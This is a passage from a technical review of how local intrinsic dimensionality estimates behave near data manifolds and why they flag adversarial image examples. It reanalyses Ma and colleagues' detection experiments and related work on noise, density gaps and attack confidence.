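Noise puts some data in the empty space between the input and the manifold. Kerber and Razanaparany model a data set in which some points are spread uniformly over the manifold and the rest uniformly through a D-dimensional unit cube. If the input x is inside the cube, the probability in a small ball of radius r around it grows as $r^D$ until the ball reaches the manifold, so LID at x exists and equals D.

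In high dimensions, however, the estimate would hardly ever show this. A ball in 784 dimensions needs a radius of about 6.8 to match the cube's volume of 1. Even with 60,000 scattered points, a ball of radius 6.7 would contain only about one of them. An input at a height of 1 or 2 would therefore still have all its nearest neighbours on the manifold, and its estimate would follow the formula for a clean plane.

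Noise in each data point matters more. Suppose every coordinate of every reference point has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When D is large, this noise separates every pair of points by nearly the same perpendicular distance, $\sigma\sqrt{2(D-m)}$. An ordinary input's neighbour distances are therefore about the same as if the data were clean and the input were at that height above the manifold. A perpendicular perturbation of length ℓ increases the square of that height by about ℓ².

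With D = 784, m = 10, s = 1 and ℓ = 1, the growth rate at σ = 0.01 is about 11.5 for an ordinary input and 21.5 for a perturbed one. At σ = 0.05, the rates are about 48.7 and 58.7. The perturbation adds 10 in both cases, but this is an 87% increase at σ = 0.01 and only a 21% increase at σ = 0.05, so perturbed inputs stand out less in noisier data.

Gaussian noise also stops the estimate from rising forever as the sample grows. The noise has some density everywhere, so at small enough radii the growth rate approaches D, the dimension of the input space, even at the perturbed input. At larger radii the estimate can exceed D, because the density increases towards the manifold. With realistic amounts of data, the neighbours of a high-dimensional input never get close enough for this limit to matter.

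### A published bound on the LID of a perturbed input

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, approached the question differently. They wanted to explain why perturbed inputs get high LID, and derived a lower and an upper bound using three points: an ordinary input a, its perturbed version b, and an ordinary reference point c. Write u for the distance from b to a, and v for the distance from b to c. Their measure of perturbation size is relative: δ is u divided by the distance from a to c. If F is the distribution of distances from b, and u is less than v, the bounds are

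$$\frac{\ln\big(F(v)/F(u)\big)}{\ln(v/u+\eta)}\;\le\;\mathrm{LID}(b)\;\le\;\frac{\ln\big(F(v)/F(u)\big)}{\ln(v/u-\eta)}$$

Without η, both sides are the formula for calculating dimension from the volumes of two balls, with probabilities in place of volumes. They then equal the average growth rate between radii u and v, on a logarithmic scale of radius. The small number η allows for the difference between the growth rate at those radii and its limit as the radius approaches zero.

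The theorem assumes that the LID at b exists, is positive and is continuous, and that F is positive at every small radius. If b is off the manifold and the data have no noise, F is zero up to the height h, so the last assumption fails. If the perturbation is exactly perpendicular to a flat manifold, u equals h, so F(u) is zero and the bounds are infinite. If the perturbation is slightly slanted, the formula gives a finite number, which is still a growth rate between two radii but doesn't bound an LID, because b has none.

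Even where the assumption holds, the bounds do not show that LID rises with the perturbation. Weerasinghe and colleagues infer a strong association from F(u) being at most 1, but a larger perturbation increases both u and F(u), which shrinks the numerator and the denominator together. If b moves along an evenly filled manifold, F follows a power law with exponent m, and the ratio without η is m for every δ. The bounds rise only if the distribution of distances around b changes suitably with δ, and the theorem does not cover how that distribution changes.

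A further theorem, for perturbations that move b away from c, has a more serious problem. It replaces v/u in the lower bound with the smaller number 1/δ, which makes the bound larger, so the result need not still be a lower bound. It fails, for example, when all three points lie on an evenly filled plane, where LID is 2, and a is perturbed by half its distance to c, at right angles to the direction of c. The supposed lower bound then approaches 2.32 as η goes to zero.

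The experiments are better evidence. Weerasinghe and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 and 5,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and picked 50 query images from each data set. They moved each query in the direction chosen by a gradient-based attack, by an amount δ that increased to 2.5. The reference point c was the query's neighbour of rank k/2, with k set to 100 or 1,000. The average LID estimate rose with δ on both data sets, as did the average upper and lower bounds.

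The off-manifold formula also predicts this. For a perpendicular perturbation of evenly spread data with m = 10, the growth rate should be 1.22 times its original value at δ = 0.5, 1.87 times at δ = 1, and 6.4 times at δ = 2.5. The experiment supports the claim that estimates rise with perturbation size, but it did not include random perturbations of the same length, which the formula predicts would raise the estimates about as much. The neighbourhoods are also hardly local, because k = 1,000 is a fifth of the larger sample and all of the smaller one.

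The experiment also cannot show whether the theorem's assumption holds, because Weerasinghe and colleagues estimated F by centring a Gaussian bump on each observed distance. This makes F positive at every radius, whether or not there are any data that close. They do report that the bounds become numerically unstable when δ is near zero.

They also found that only 5.56% of the perturbations on MNIST, and 0.65% on CIFAR-10, moved the image towards c, which they take as preliminary support for the intuition that gradient attacks push inputs away from ordinary data. But most random perturbations would also move the image away from c. This happens whenever δ is more than twice the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the direction from the image to c. In 784 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 0.04 in size for a random direction, so at δ = 0.25 more than 99.9% of random perturbations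 move the image away from c.

### Are adversarial examples off the manifold?

The formula explains high estimates at adversarial examples only if those examples lie some distance from the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using data whose manifold they knew. Their data set, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, the possible images form a manifold of at most six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space.

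They attacked classifiers trained on these images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they then searched for the closest transformation of the same letter in the same typeface. This was nearly always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation. The attack had therefore moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold, and h can be taken as the full length of the perturbation.

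The manifold is unknown for EMNIST, a collection of real handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each test image by the flat space through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from the attacked image to this space was again about the length of the perturbation. The approximation is crude, but we don't need it to see that some attacked images lie off the manifold. Certain background pixels have the same value in every EMNIST image, so an attack that changes one of them produces an image with zero probability.

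These results are good evidence of where attacked inputs lie, but they do not show that attacks favour perpendicular directions. Random noise would have passed the same test, because random displacements are also nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. In 784 dimensions, a random displacement that starts on a 50-dimensional space ends at a distance from it of about 97% of the displacement's length. For a six-dimensional space, the figure is over 99%.

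Stutz and colleagues argue separately that gradients point off the manifold. If a classifier has learned its task well, its expected loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near x. Small moves along the manifold then leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. Real losses are only roughly constant, however, and many attacks follow the sign of each gradient coordinate instead of the gradient itself. In two dimensions, for example, a gradient of (2, 1) becomes a step of (1, 1), which has a tenth of its squared length perpendicular to the gradient. The argument therefore makes it plausible that the first step is mostly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) also treats perpendicular components as dominant in ordinary gradient attacks, and proposes an attack that suppresses them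 by operations such as resizing the image.

If noise and adversarial perturbations both point away from the data manifold at nearly right angles, perturbations of equal size should give nearly equal estimates in pixel space. Ma and colleagues trained their detector to classify noisy copies of images as harmless, and they gave each copy a perturbation of the same magnitude as its adversarial counterpart. Distance from the manifold in pixel space would then barely distinguish the two, so the detector would have to rely on how the network's inner layers transform them. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues report that the gap in estimates between adversarial and ordinary images widens in deeper layers.

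There is also evidence that adversarial attacks move the outputs of neural networks off the manifold. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP and similar models, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. For one version of CLIP, adversarial embeddings had more of their squared length in directions where ordinary embeddings hardly vary. They were also further from the flat space spanned by the ten directions in which ordinary embeddings vary most. But the distributions of adversarial and ordinary embeddings also differed strongly along the leading directions, so the attacks moved embeddings both within and outside the usual directions of variation.

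The accompanying theory is less convincing. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assume that both kinds of embedding follow Gaussian distributions, and derive an optimal adversarial embedding by multiplying each component of the original by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_j+\lambda}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the variance of ordinary embeddings in direction j and λ is a positive constant. They conclude that the attack suppresses components along the manifold and amplifies those perpendicular to it. Yet the factor is below 1 in every direction, so no component grows in absolute terms. If the manifold were a flat space through the origin along the leading directions, this change would bring the embedding closer to it. It could still take the embedding off a curved shell, a shape that they cite earlier work as finding in CLIP. The measurements are therefore better support for their conclusion than the derivation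 is.

Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues made them by changing the parameters that generate an image instead of its pixels. On FONTS these parameters were shift, shear, scale and rotation, and on real data they were the inputs to an image generator trained on each class. These images show meaningful changes, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail, and count as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and on EMNIST they were also closer to the approximated manifold. As classifiers saw more training data and made fewer ordinary test errors, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

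An on-manifold adversarial example has h = 0, so the formula predicts no increase in its estimate. It could still get a high estimate if the data around it were sparse or uneven, but a detector that relies on height would miss it.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, made inputs that look very different from the original but get the same answer from the model, and found them spread widely through the input space. Inputs far from all the data should get very high estimates, but they are little evidence of where ordinary adversarial examples lie, since those stay close to the original by design.

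Salvatore and colleagues argue that attacks succeed because the dimension of a network's confident sets is too high. They predicted that random images would be further from these sets in networks whose confident sets have lower dimension, and report that a test confirmed it. Their explanation is compatible with the off-manifold account, because an adversarial example can be inside a high-dimensional confident set and still be some distance from the manifold of real images.

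## How sparse and uneven data raise the estimate

An input can get a high estimate even if it lies on the same line or surface as the data, because the estimate also depends on how the density of the data changes around the input. Unusual inputs tend to have few data points near them, but low density alone does not change the estimate.

### Thinning the data evenly

Suppose data lie evenly on a plane, and we delete 99 of every 100 points at random. The density falls to a hundredth, so the typical distance to each of the k nearest neighbours grows tenfold. The estimate depends only on the ratios between these distances, so it has the same probability distribution as before. In m dimensions, keeping a fraction q of the data multiplies every typical distance by $q^{-1/m}$, and the ratios again stay the same.

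Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give a short proof for the two nearest neighbours, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let $v_1$ be the volume of the ball out to the first neighbour, and $v_2$ the volume of the shell between the first and the second. If the density is constant, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random quantities with the same average, which is inversely proportional to the density. Since

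$$\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m=1+\frac{v_2}{v_1}$$

the density cancels, and only m affects the distribution of $r_2/r_1$.

Sparse data still affect the estimate indirectly, because the ball around the input has to be larger to contain its k nearest neighbours, and the density can vary more inside a larger ball. Denti and colleagues point out that the density has to be roughly constant only as far out as the neighbours in use, but that even this may fail where data are scarce.

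### The effect of a changing density

On a flat manifold, F(r) is the volume of a ball times the average density inside it, and F′(r) is the area of the ball's rim times the average density on the rim. The volume is proportional to $r^m$ and the area is its derivative, so

$$\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}=m\times\frac{\text{average density on the rim}}{\text{average density inside the ball}}$$

The growth rate exceeds m whenever the data are denser at the rim than inside.

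For small balls, the Laplacian of the density determines this ratio. The Laplacian, Δp, is the sum of the second derivatives of the density p along m perpendicular axes. As *Elliptic partial differential equations from an elementary viewpoint* (2021) explains, it measures how far the average value near a point differs from the value at the point itself. It is positive at the bottom of a valley in the density and negative at the top of a peak. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) gives the standard expansions of both averages:

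$$\text{rim}\approx p+\frac{r^2\Delta p}{2m},\qquad \text{ball}\approx p+\frac{r^2\Delta p}{2(m+2)}$$

Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by m gives

$$\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}\approx m+\frac{r^2\,\Delta p}{(m+2)\,p}$$

where p and Δp are the values at the input. A steady slope in the density has no effect at this order, because the extra data on one side make up for the missing data on the other. Low density matters only because p is in the denominator: the same upward curve in the density has more effect where there is little density to start with.

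The estimate from many neighbours also averages over radii smaller than R, where the correction is smaller. Substituting the expansion into the harmonic mean shows that the estimate shifts by only m/(m+2) times as much as the growth rate at R. This fraction is a third for m = 1 and five sixths for m = 10.

### The tail of a normal distribution

If the data follow a standard normal distribution on a line and the input lies on the same line, then m = 1, there are no other directions, and Δp/p at position x is x² − 1. At radius 1, the growth rate is 0.71 at the centre and 2.4 three standard deviations out. It is higher there because nearly all the data in the ball lie on the side facing the centre, and most of them are close to the ball's edge.

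The expansion gives 0.67 and 3.7 for these two cases. It overshoots in the tail because the density changes about 400-fold across the ball, which is too much for a second-order formula. At radius 0.5 in the tail, it gives 1.67, and the exact value is 1.54. One standard deviation from the centre, Δp is zero, and the exact growth rate at radius 0.5 is within half a percent of 1.

A quite different estimator has the same error. Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, add Gaussian noise to the data and estimate the dimension from how fast the density at the input changes as the noise grows. Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2024), in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods*, calculated what this method returns when the densities are exact. For small noise with variance t in each coordinate, the result is approximately m + tΔp/p. This matches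 the growth-rate expansion if t = r²/(m+2), which is the variance along each axis of points spread evenly through a ball of radius r.

At r = 1 on the line, t is one third, and their exact formula for a normal distribution gives an estimate of 0.75 at the centre and 2.44 three standard deviations out. The method uses no neighbour distances, so the overestimate in the tail does not come from the k-neighbour formula. They warn that estimates are less reliable in regions of low probability.

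Uneven density can raise or lower estimates. For a normal distribution, estimates at a fixed small radius rise in the tails and fall near the centre, and these changes cancel over the whole distribution because x² averages 1. The average estimate over a data set can therefore look about right even when the estimates at outlying points are much too high.

Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues (2019) measured such averages in *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, using samples of 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate averaged 4.8 with even sampling and 4.6 with uneven sampling. Stronger skew can have a much larger effect, as it did on Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's 10- and 20-dimensional spheres, where the density probably varied too much within each neighbourhood for the small-radius expansion to apply.

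Gomtsyan and colleagues also propose a correction. They compute the estimate for a range of k, fit a quadratic curve to the results as a function of the k-NN distance, and take the curve's value at distance zero. On the unevenly sampled sphere, the corrected estimate was 4.9. The fit also corrects for the manifold's curvature, which affects the estimate at the same order in R as uneven density does. But the method assumes that the density at the input is above zero.

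### A gap in the data

Now let the data form two equal clusters on a line, spread evenly over the intervals from −1.1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1.1, with the input at 0. Every data point is between 0.9 and 1.1 away from it, and F(r) = (r − 0.9)/0.2 in that range. The growth rate is

$$\frac{r}{r-0.9}$$

or 5.5 at r = 1.1. The estimate from all the data is higher, because the growth rate is higher at smaller radii. The average of ln(1.1/r) over the two clusters is 0.097, so the estimate is about 10.3, although the data and the input all lie on one line.

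The expansion cannot describe this case, since p and Δp are both zero at the input. The cause is an empty ball around it. If no data lie within a distance g of the input, each neighbour's ln(R/r) is at most ln(R/g), and so

$$\hat m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\ln(R/g)}$$

This minimum is 1.4 if the empty ball reaches half as far as the k-th neighbour, 9.5 if it reaches 90% as far and 99.5 if it reaches 99% as far. The minimum holds regardless of the dimension of the data or the reason for the empty ball. g is the height h for an input above a manifold and the distance to the nearest edge of the data for an input in a gap.

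Whether the input at 0 is off the manifold depends partly on how the manifold is defined. The input is on the manifold, in a gap in the data, if the manifold is the whole line, but 0.9 away from it if the manifold is only the two intervals. The direction of the displacement affects the estimate modestly. An input 0.9 above an evenly filled line, with the same R of 1.1, would get an estimate of about 7.8 instead of 10.3.

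Data with many dimensions also leave an empty ball around an ordinary input. If 20 neighbours are spread evenly through an m-dimensional ball around the input, the nearest is typically about $20^{-1/m}$ times as far away as the farthest. That ratio is 5% for m = 1, 74% for m = 10 and 86% for m = 20. An empty ball is therefore evidence of a gap, or of distance from the manifold, only if it is larger than expected for the manifold's dimension.

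### Gaps and smooth valleys respond differently to more data

A smooth valley in the density contains some data even at its lowest point, so the k-NN distance shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and the correction shrinks with the square of that distance. In a gap, the k-NN distance cannot fall below g, and the neighbours cluster just beyond the edge.

The table compares the two for 20 neighbours, leaving out sampling noise. The tail input is three standard deviations from the centre of a standard normal distribution. The same estimates apply to an input in the smooth valley midway between two equal normal clusters whose centres are each three standard deviations away, because the distances from the input to the data have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

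| Data points | k-NN distance, normal tail or valley | Estimate | k-NN distance, gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.16 | 2.7 | 0.940 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.7 | 0.904 | 451 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.9004 | 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.90004 | 45,000 |

The correction that Gomtsyan and colleagues propose would raise the estimate further in the gap. At the input 0, the estimate is 19.3 when R is 1.0 and 10.3 when R is 1.1. A straight line through these two values reaches 109 when R is 0.

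Larger samples can therefore distinguish a valley from a gap in principle, but they do not easily distinguish a gap from height above the manifold. If a gap has a smooth edge, the part of the ball that extends past that edge is a thin cap, whose volume grows as the (m+1)/2 power of its thickness. The estimate then rises with the sample size n roughly as $n^{2/(m+1)}$, compared with $n^{2/m}$ for an input above the manifold. For m = 10 the exponents are 0.18 and 0.20, a difference that would be very hard to detect in real data.

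In high dimensions, a valley in the data density is hard to tell from a gap in practice. For example, in a ten-dimensional standard normal distribution, LID is 10 at an input 6.3 from the centre, which is twice the typical distance. With about 28,000 data points, the 20th neighbour of that input is roughly 4.0 away, and the growth rate at that radius is about 15. Lowering the growth rate to 11 would require a 20th-neighbour distance of about 0.7, and so around 10¹⁵ data points. At any realistic sample size, the estimate at this input would stay high, much as it would if the input were in a gap.

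Small batches weaken the effect of a gap, as they do the effect of height, but increase the correction for a smooth valley. For m = 10 and the same k, that correction is about 3.6 times larger with a batch of 100 points than with 60,000.

Uneven data density probably explains little of the difference in pixel space between the estimates for an adversarial image and its original. Stutz and colleagues found that attacks move images almost at right angles to the manifold, so the nearest point on the manifold hardly changes, and neither does the density around it. If the original was in a sparse region between denser ones, both images get a raised estimate. Unevenness better explains why some unaltered inputs, such as the outliers that Anderberg and colleagues mention, have much higher estimates than others.

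### Chance variation among few neighbours

Even when the density is uniform, a random sample has clumps and holes. With few neighbours, one hole near the input is enough to raise the estimate. If the power law is exact, the values of m·ln(R/r) for the neighbours inside the ball are independent draws from an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. An average of k such values has a relative standard deviation of 1/√k, which is where the 22% error at k = 20 comes from. Binnie and colleagues give the variance of the unbiased version of the estimate as m²/(k−3), which makes the error slightly larger, at 24%.

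Large overestimates are also more common than equally large underestimates, because the estimate is the reciprocal of an average. At k = 20, the unbiased version is at least 50% too high for 3.7% of inputs, even with perfectly uniform data. Among 10,000 ordinary images with a true dimension of 10, about 370 would get an estimate of 15 or more by chance. At k = 100, we should expect fewer than one. A single high estimate from 20 neighbours is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual about the input.

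However, sampling error cannot explain all the variation in published estimates. Amsaleg and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours for each MNIST estimate, so chance should make the estimates vary by only about 0.2, but their standard deviation was 2.7. Most of that spread must come from real differences in the dimension, density or curvature of the data around each digit.

Using more neighbours reduces the noise but enlarges the ball. Binnie and colleagues state that estimators of this kind converge to the true dimension when the number of neighbours, k, grows without limit while k as a share of the sample shrinks to zero. The small batches that Ma and colleagues used do not come close to meeting either condition. In the normal-tail example, the input is three standard deviations from the mean, and a ball around it that holds 20 of the 100 points reaches to within 0.84 standard deviations of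 the mean. The estimate of 2.7 therefore reflects the shape of a large part of the distribution, not the number of directions near the input.

*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes the same trade-off, with the largest bias where the density changes rapidly among the k neighbours. Its method chooses k separately for each point by comparing a model in which the density varies between the point and its next neighbour with one in which it doesn't. An input in a gap should fail this test quickly, because its neighbours have much closer neighbours of their own. The failure would at least warn the user that the estimate's assumption of constant density does not hold there.

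Averaging can also reduce noise. Péter, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation*, compute the estimate on many random subsets of the data and take the mean. This reduced both the variance and the overall error across broad ranges of settings. But if each subset contains a tenth of the data and k stays the same, the k neighbours make up ten times as large a share of the sample, so the ball must be larger to include them. Ma and colleagues used a single random batch, which has the same drawback without the benefit of averaging.

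In *MESS*, Thordsen and Schubert instead add artificial points, for example 50 for each original, drawn from distributions fitted to the data nearby. This gives many more neighbours within the same radius, and in their tests the estimates improved but took more computation. They also report that the added points can fill gaps in the original data. Filling a gap removes a spurious high estimate if the gap is an accident of sampling, but it would hide the feature that made the input unusual if the distribution really is empty there.

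## What the estimate measures inside a trained classifier

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a new list of numbers, so an input can be close to ordinary images at one layer and far from them at the next. Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer, and their 2018 experiments are still the main evidence that adversarial examples get high estimates. The results also help distinguish the explanations, which lead to different predictions for different layers and attacks.

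### The 2018 experiments

Ma and colleagues trained one convolutional network on each of three collections of small images with ten classes each: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The 5-layer MNIST network classified 99.3% of test images correctly, the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network 84.6%, and the 6-layer SVHN network 92.2%. Ma and colleagues discarded the images that the networks got wrong, then used 80% of the rest to train detectors and 20% to evaluate them.

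They made adversarial examples with five attacks:

- The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step along the gradient of the loss.
- BIM-a takes many small steps of this kind and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake.
- BIM-b takes the same small steps but always completes 50 of them, which usually carries the image well past the decision boundary.
- JSMA repeatedly changes the two most influential pixels.
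- The optimisation attack (Opt), by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

Ma and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a noisy one whose perturbation had the same length. For JSMA, they set as many random pixels to black or white as the attack had changed.

Ma and colleagues estimated LID for every image at every layer, using the k nearest ordinary images in a batch of 100. They used k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN because these values gave the best detection in cross-validation. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each layer's estimate by a learned weight and adds up the results, to separate adversarial images from ordinary and noisy ones.

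They compared LID with two other measures. Kernel density adds up smooth bumps centred on the reference points, so it is high where ordinary data are dense. Bayesian uncertainty is the variation in the network's output over 50 runs, each with a different random set of units switched off. The table gives the AUCs in per cent.

| Images | Measure | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
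| MNIST | Kernel density | 78.12 | 98.14 | 98.61 | 68.77 | 95.15 |
| MNIST | Bayesian uncertainty | 32.37 | 91.55 | 25.46 | 88.74 | 71.30 |
| MNIST | Both combined | 82.43 | 99.20 | 98.81 | 90.12 | 95.35 |
| MNIST | LID | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 64.92 | 68.38 | 98.70 | 85.77 | 91.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayesian uncertainty | 70.53 | 81.60 | 97.32 | 87.36 | 91.39 |
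| CIFAR-10 | Both combined | 70.40 | 81.33 | 98.90 | 88.91 | 93.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| SVHN | Kernel density | 70.39 | 77.18 | 99.57 | 86.46 | 87.41 |
| SVHN | Bayesian uncertainty | 86.78 | 84.07 | 86.93 | 91.33 | 87.13 |
| SVHN | Both combined | 86.86 | 83.63 | 99.52 | 93.19 | 90.66 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

LID scored highest in all fifteen comparisons. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.15 to 14.5 percentage points, though Ma and colleagues describe the margins as large throughout.

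Plots of 100 images from each collection are better evidence than these AUCs that adversarial images get high estimates. A logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight, so the AUCs could also reflect low estimates for adversarial images. In the plots, which use the optimisation attack, adversarial images clearly have higher estimates than ordinary and noisy ones, at the last layer for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and at the layer before it for MNIST.

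Ma and colleagues also trained a detector on FGM examples alone and tested it on the other four attacks. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 82.30% for BIM-a, 91.61% for BIM-b, 89.93% for JSMA and 93.32% for Opt. They conclude that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. A simpler reading is that the attacks change the estimates in similar ways at the same layers. Extra dimensions, distance from the data manifold or sparse neighbours could each cause this.

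### Distance in pixel space is not enough

If the estimates depended only on how far an attack had moved the image in pixel space, the detector would rank an adversarial image above a noisy one only half of the time. Even if it ranked every adversarial image above every ordinary one, its AUC would be at most 75%, the average of 50% and 100%, because the test set had equal numbers of noisy and ordinary images. All fifteen AUCs for LID are above 82%. (The limit is less exact for JSMA, where the noise matched the number of changed pixels and not the length of the change.)

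The length of the perturbation does not predict the AUC either. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation attack moved images by 0.37 on average, the least of the five attacks, and LID detected it with an AUC of 98.94%. FGM moved them by 2.74, and the AUC was 82.38%. Across the five attacks, the rank correlation between perturbation length and AUC is 0.1.

Height above the manifold may still raise the estimate in pixel space, but too little to detect in these experiments. If s, the neighbourhood's radius along the manifold, is 10, a height of 0.37 raises the growth rate by 0.14% and a height of 2.74 raises it by 7.5%. Both increases are small compared with the 22% sampling error of an estimate from 20 neighbours.

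Counting an adversarial image's original as one of its neighbours could also hide the effect of height. The algorithm takes reference images from the same batch that it alters, so the original is in the batch, but Ma and colleagues do not say whether it counts. If it did, and it were 30 times closer than the farthest neighbour, it would reduce an estimate of 10 to about 4. It would have much the same effect on the estimate for a noisy copy.

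### The signal comes from the last layers

The CIFAR-10 network has 26 stages, counting the input, pooling, dropout and softmax separately. For the optimisation attack, the estimates did not separate adversarial images from the others at the input or at any of the 17 convolution and pooling stages. The estimates differed only in the dense layers, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer, and the difference was largest at the softmax.

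The softmax turns the network's ten class scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. Nine of these numbers determine the tenth, so the output has at most nine dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the signal came from the many directions available to the attack in pixel space, we would expect it to be strongest near the input rather than at the softmax, which has the fewest dimensions of any layer.

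Adversarial outputs may vary in all nine dimensions while ordinary outputs vary in perhaps one or two, as a defender of the extra-dimensions account could argue. The estimate would not measure this difference, because the neighbours in the experiment are all ordinary images. The published plots rescale the estimates to between 0 and 1, so they do not show whether any estimate was above nine.

LID can also give a strong signal at an even smaller output layer. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, applied the method to networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They estimated LID only at the last layer, where a point has at most two coordinates for their two-class data set. On that data set, LID detected direct attacks with AUCs between 82% and 97% across three networks and three attacks. With four classes,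 the range was 56% to 95%, so allowing more dimensions did not make detection easier. Chen and Wu did not include noisy controls, and their networks were much less accurate than those of Ma and colleagues.

The noisy images in Ma and colleagues' experiment suggest a better explanation. At the softmax of the CIFAR-10 network, the curves for noisy and ordinary images coincide, although the noise is as long as the adversarial perturbation. The noise differs from the perturbation in its direction. To a first approximation, a small step changes a network's output in proportion to the step's component along the relevant gradient. For a random step in 3,072 dimensions, this component is typically 1/√3072, or about 1/55, of the step's length. A step along the gradient therefore moves the output about 55 times as far as random noise of equal length.

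According to the formula for height, if noise moves an image's activations 0.02s away from the flat surface on which ordinary activations lie, the growth rate rises by 0.04%. If an attack of the same length moves them 55 times as far, to 1.1s, the growth rate is 2.2 times its original value. Displacement can therefore explain why the estimate distinguishes attacks from noise, if we measure the displacement in the layer's own representation.

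### A cluster illustration

A flat surface is a poor model of ordinary data at the softmax output. When a network is confident, it gives one class a probability near 1 and the others near 0, so the outputs for correctly classified images form ten tight clusters, one for each class. Any two clusters are about √2 (1.41) apart.

With about ten images per class in a batch of 100, an ordinary image has about nine neighbours in its own class and, at k = 20, eleven in others. In the following illustration the distances are invented, but they are roughly what this arrangement would produce. If nine neighbours are at distance 0.01 and eleven at 1.4, the estimate is

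$$\left(\frac{9}{20}\ln\frac{1.4}{0.01}\right)^{-1}\approx 0.45$$

Now suppose an attack moves the output out of its cluster, so that nine neighbours are at 0.3 and eleven at 1.2. The estimate becomes

$$\left(\frac{9}{20}\ln\frac{1.2}{0.3}\right)^{-1}\approx 1.6$$

The estimate has more than tripled, but the reference images have not moved and their dimension has not changed. In both cases, the estimate depends only on the number of neighbours in the near group and the ratio of the far distance to the near distance. If random noise increased the near distance from 0.01 to 0.012, the estimate would rise only to 0.47.

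The optimisation attack should have an even larger effect. By default it stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, when the original class and the wrong class have almost equal probabilities. If each is 0.5, the output is 0.71 from the clusters of those two classes and 1.22 from the other eight. If the batch has only 18 images from those two classes, the other 2 of the 20 neighbours come from elsewhere and the estimate is 2.0. If the two classes supply all 20 neighbours, the distances are nearly identical and the estimate can be very large. For example, if the distances are spread evenly over a range of 2%, the estimate is about 100, even though the space has only nine dimensions.

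The estimate is high whether the manifold is defined as the ten clusters, which puts this output off the manifold, or as the whole nine-dimensional set of possible outputs, which puts it in a gap within the manifold. A point between two intervals on a line can be described in the same two ways.

A larger batch does not by itself make the neighbourhood local. Ma and colleagues also tried batches of 1,000, and the best AUC improved, but they varied k from 10% to 90% of the batch. The smallest k was therefore 100, while an ordinary image would have about 99 others of its class in the batch, so even the smallest neighbourhood had to include other classes. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) reports a related objection, that the formula mixes growth rates close to the point with growth rates over large distances inside the network.

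### Attacks with higher confidence

If the estimate is high because an adversarial output lies between clusters, it should fall when the attack moves the output into the wrong class's cluster. The optimisation attack controls this with a confidence setting, κ, which is the margin by which the wrong class's pre-softmax score must exceed the right class's. Ma and colleagues used κ = 0.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested five confidence levels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Ma and colleagues' networks and detector settings. They first trained and tested a separate detector at each level, then trained one detector on examples from all five levels. The table gives the AUCs for the optimisation attack.

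| Confidence κ | MNIST, same κ | MNIST, mixed κ | CIFAR-10, same κ | CIFAR-10, mixed κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.19 | 82.75 | 99.05 | 84.18 |
| 10 | 85.99 | 82.30 | 93.87 | 83.18 |
| 20 | 78.61 | 76.19 | 83.24 | 82.24 |
| 30 | 77.75 | 75.10 | 82.87 | 82.00 |
| 40 | 81.94 | 77.62 | 82.87 | 82.09 |

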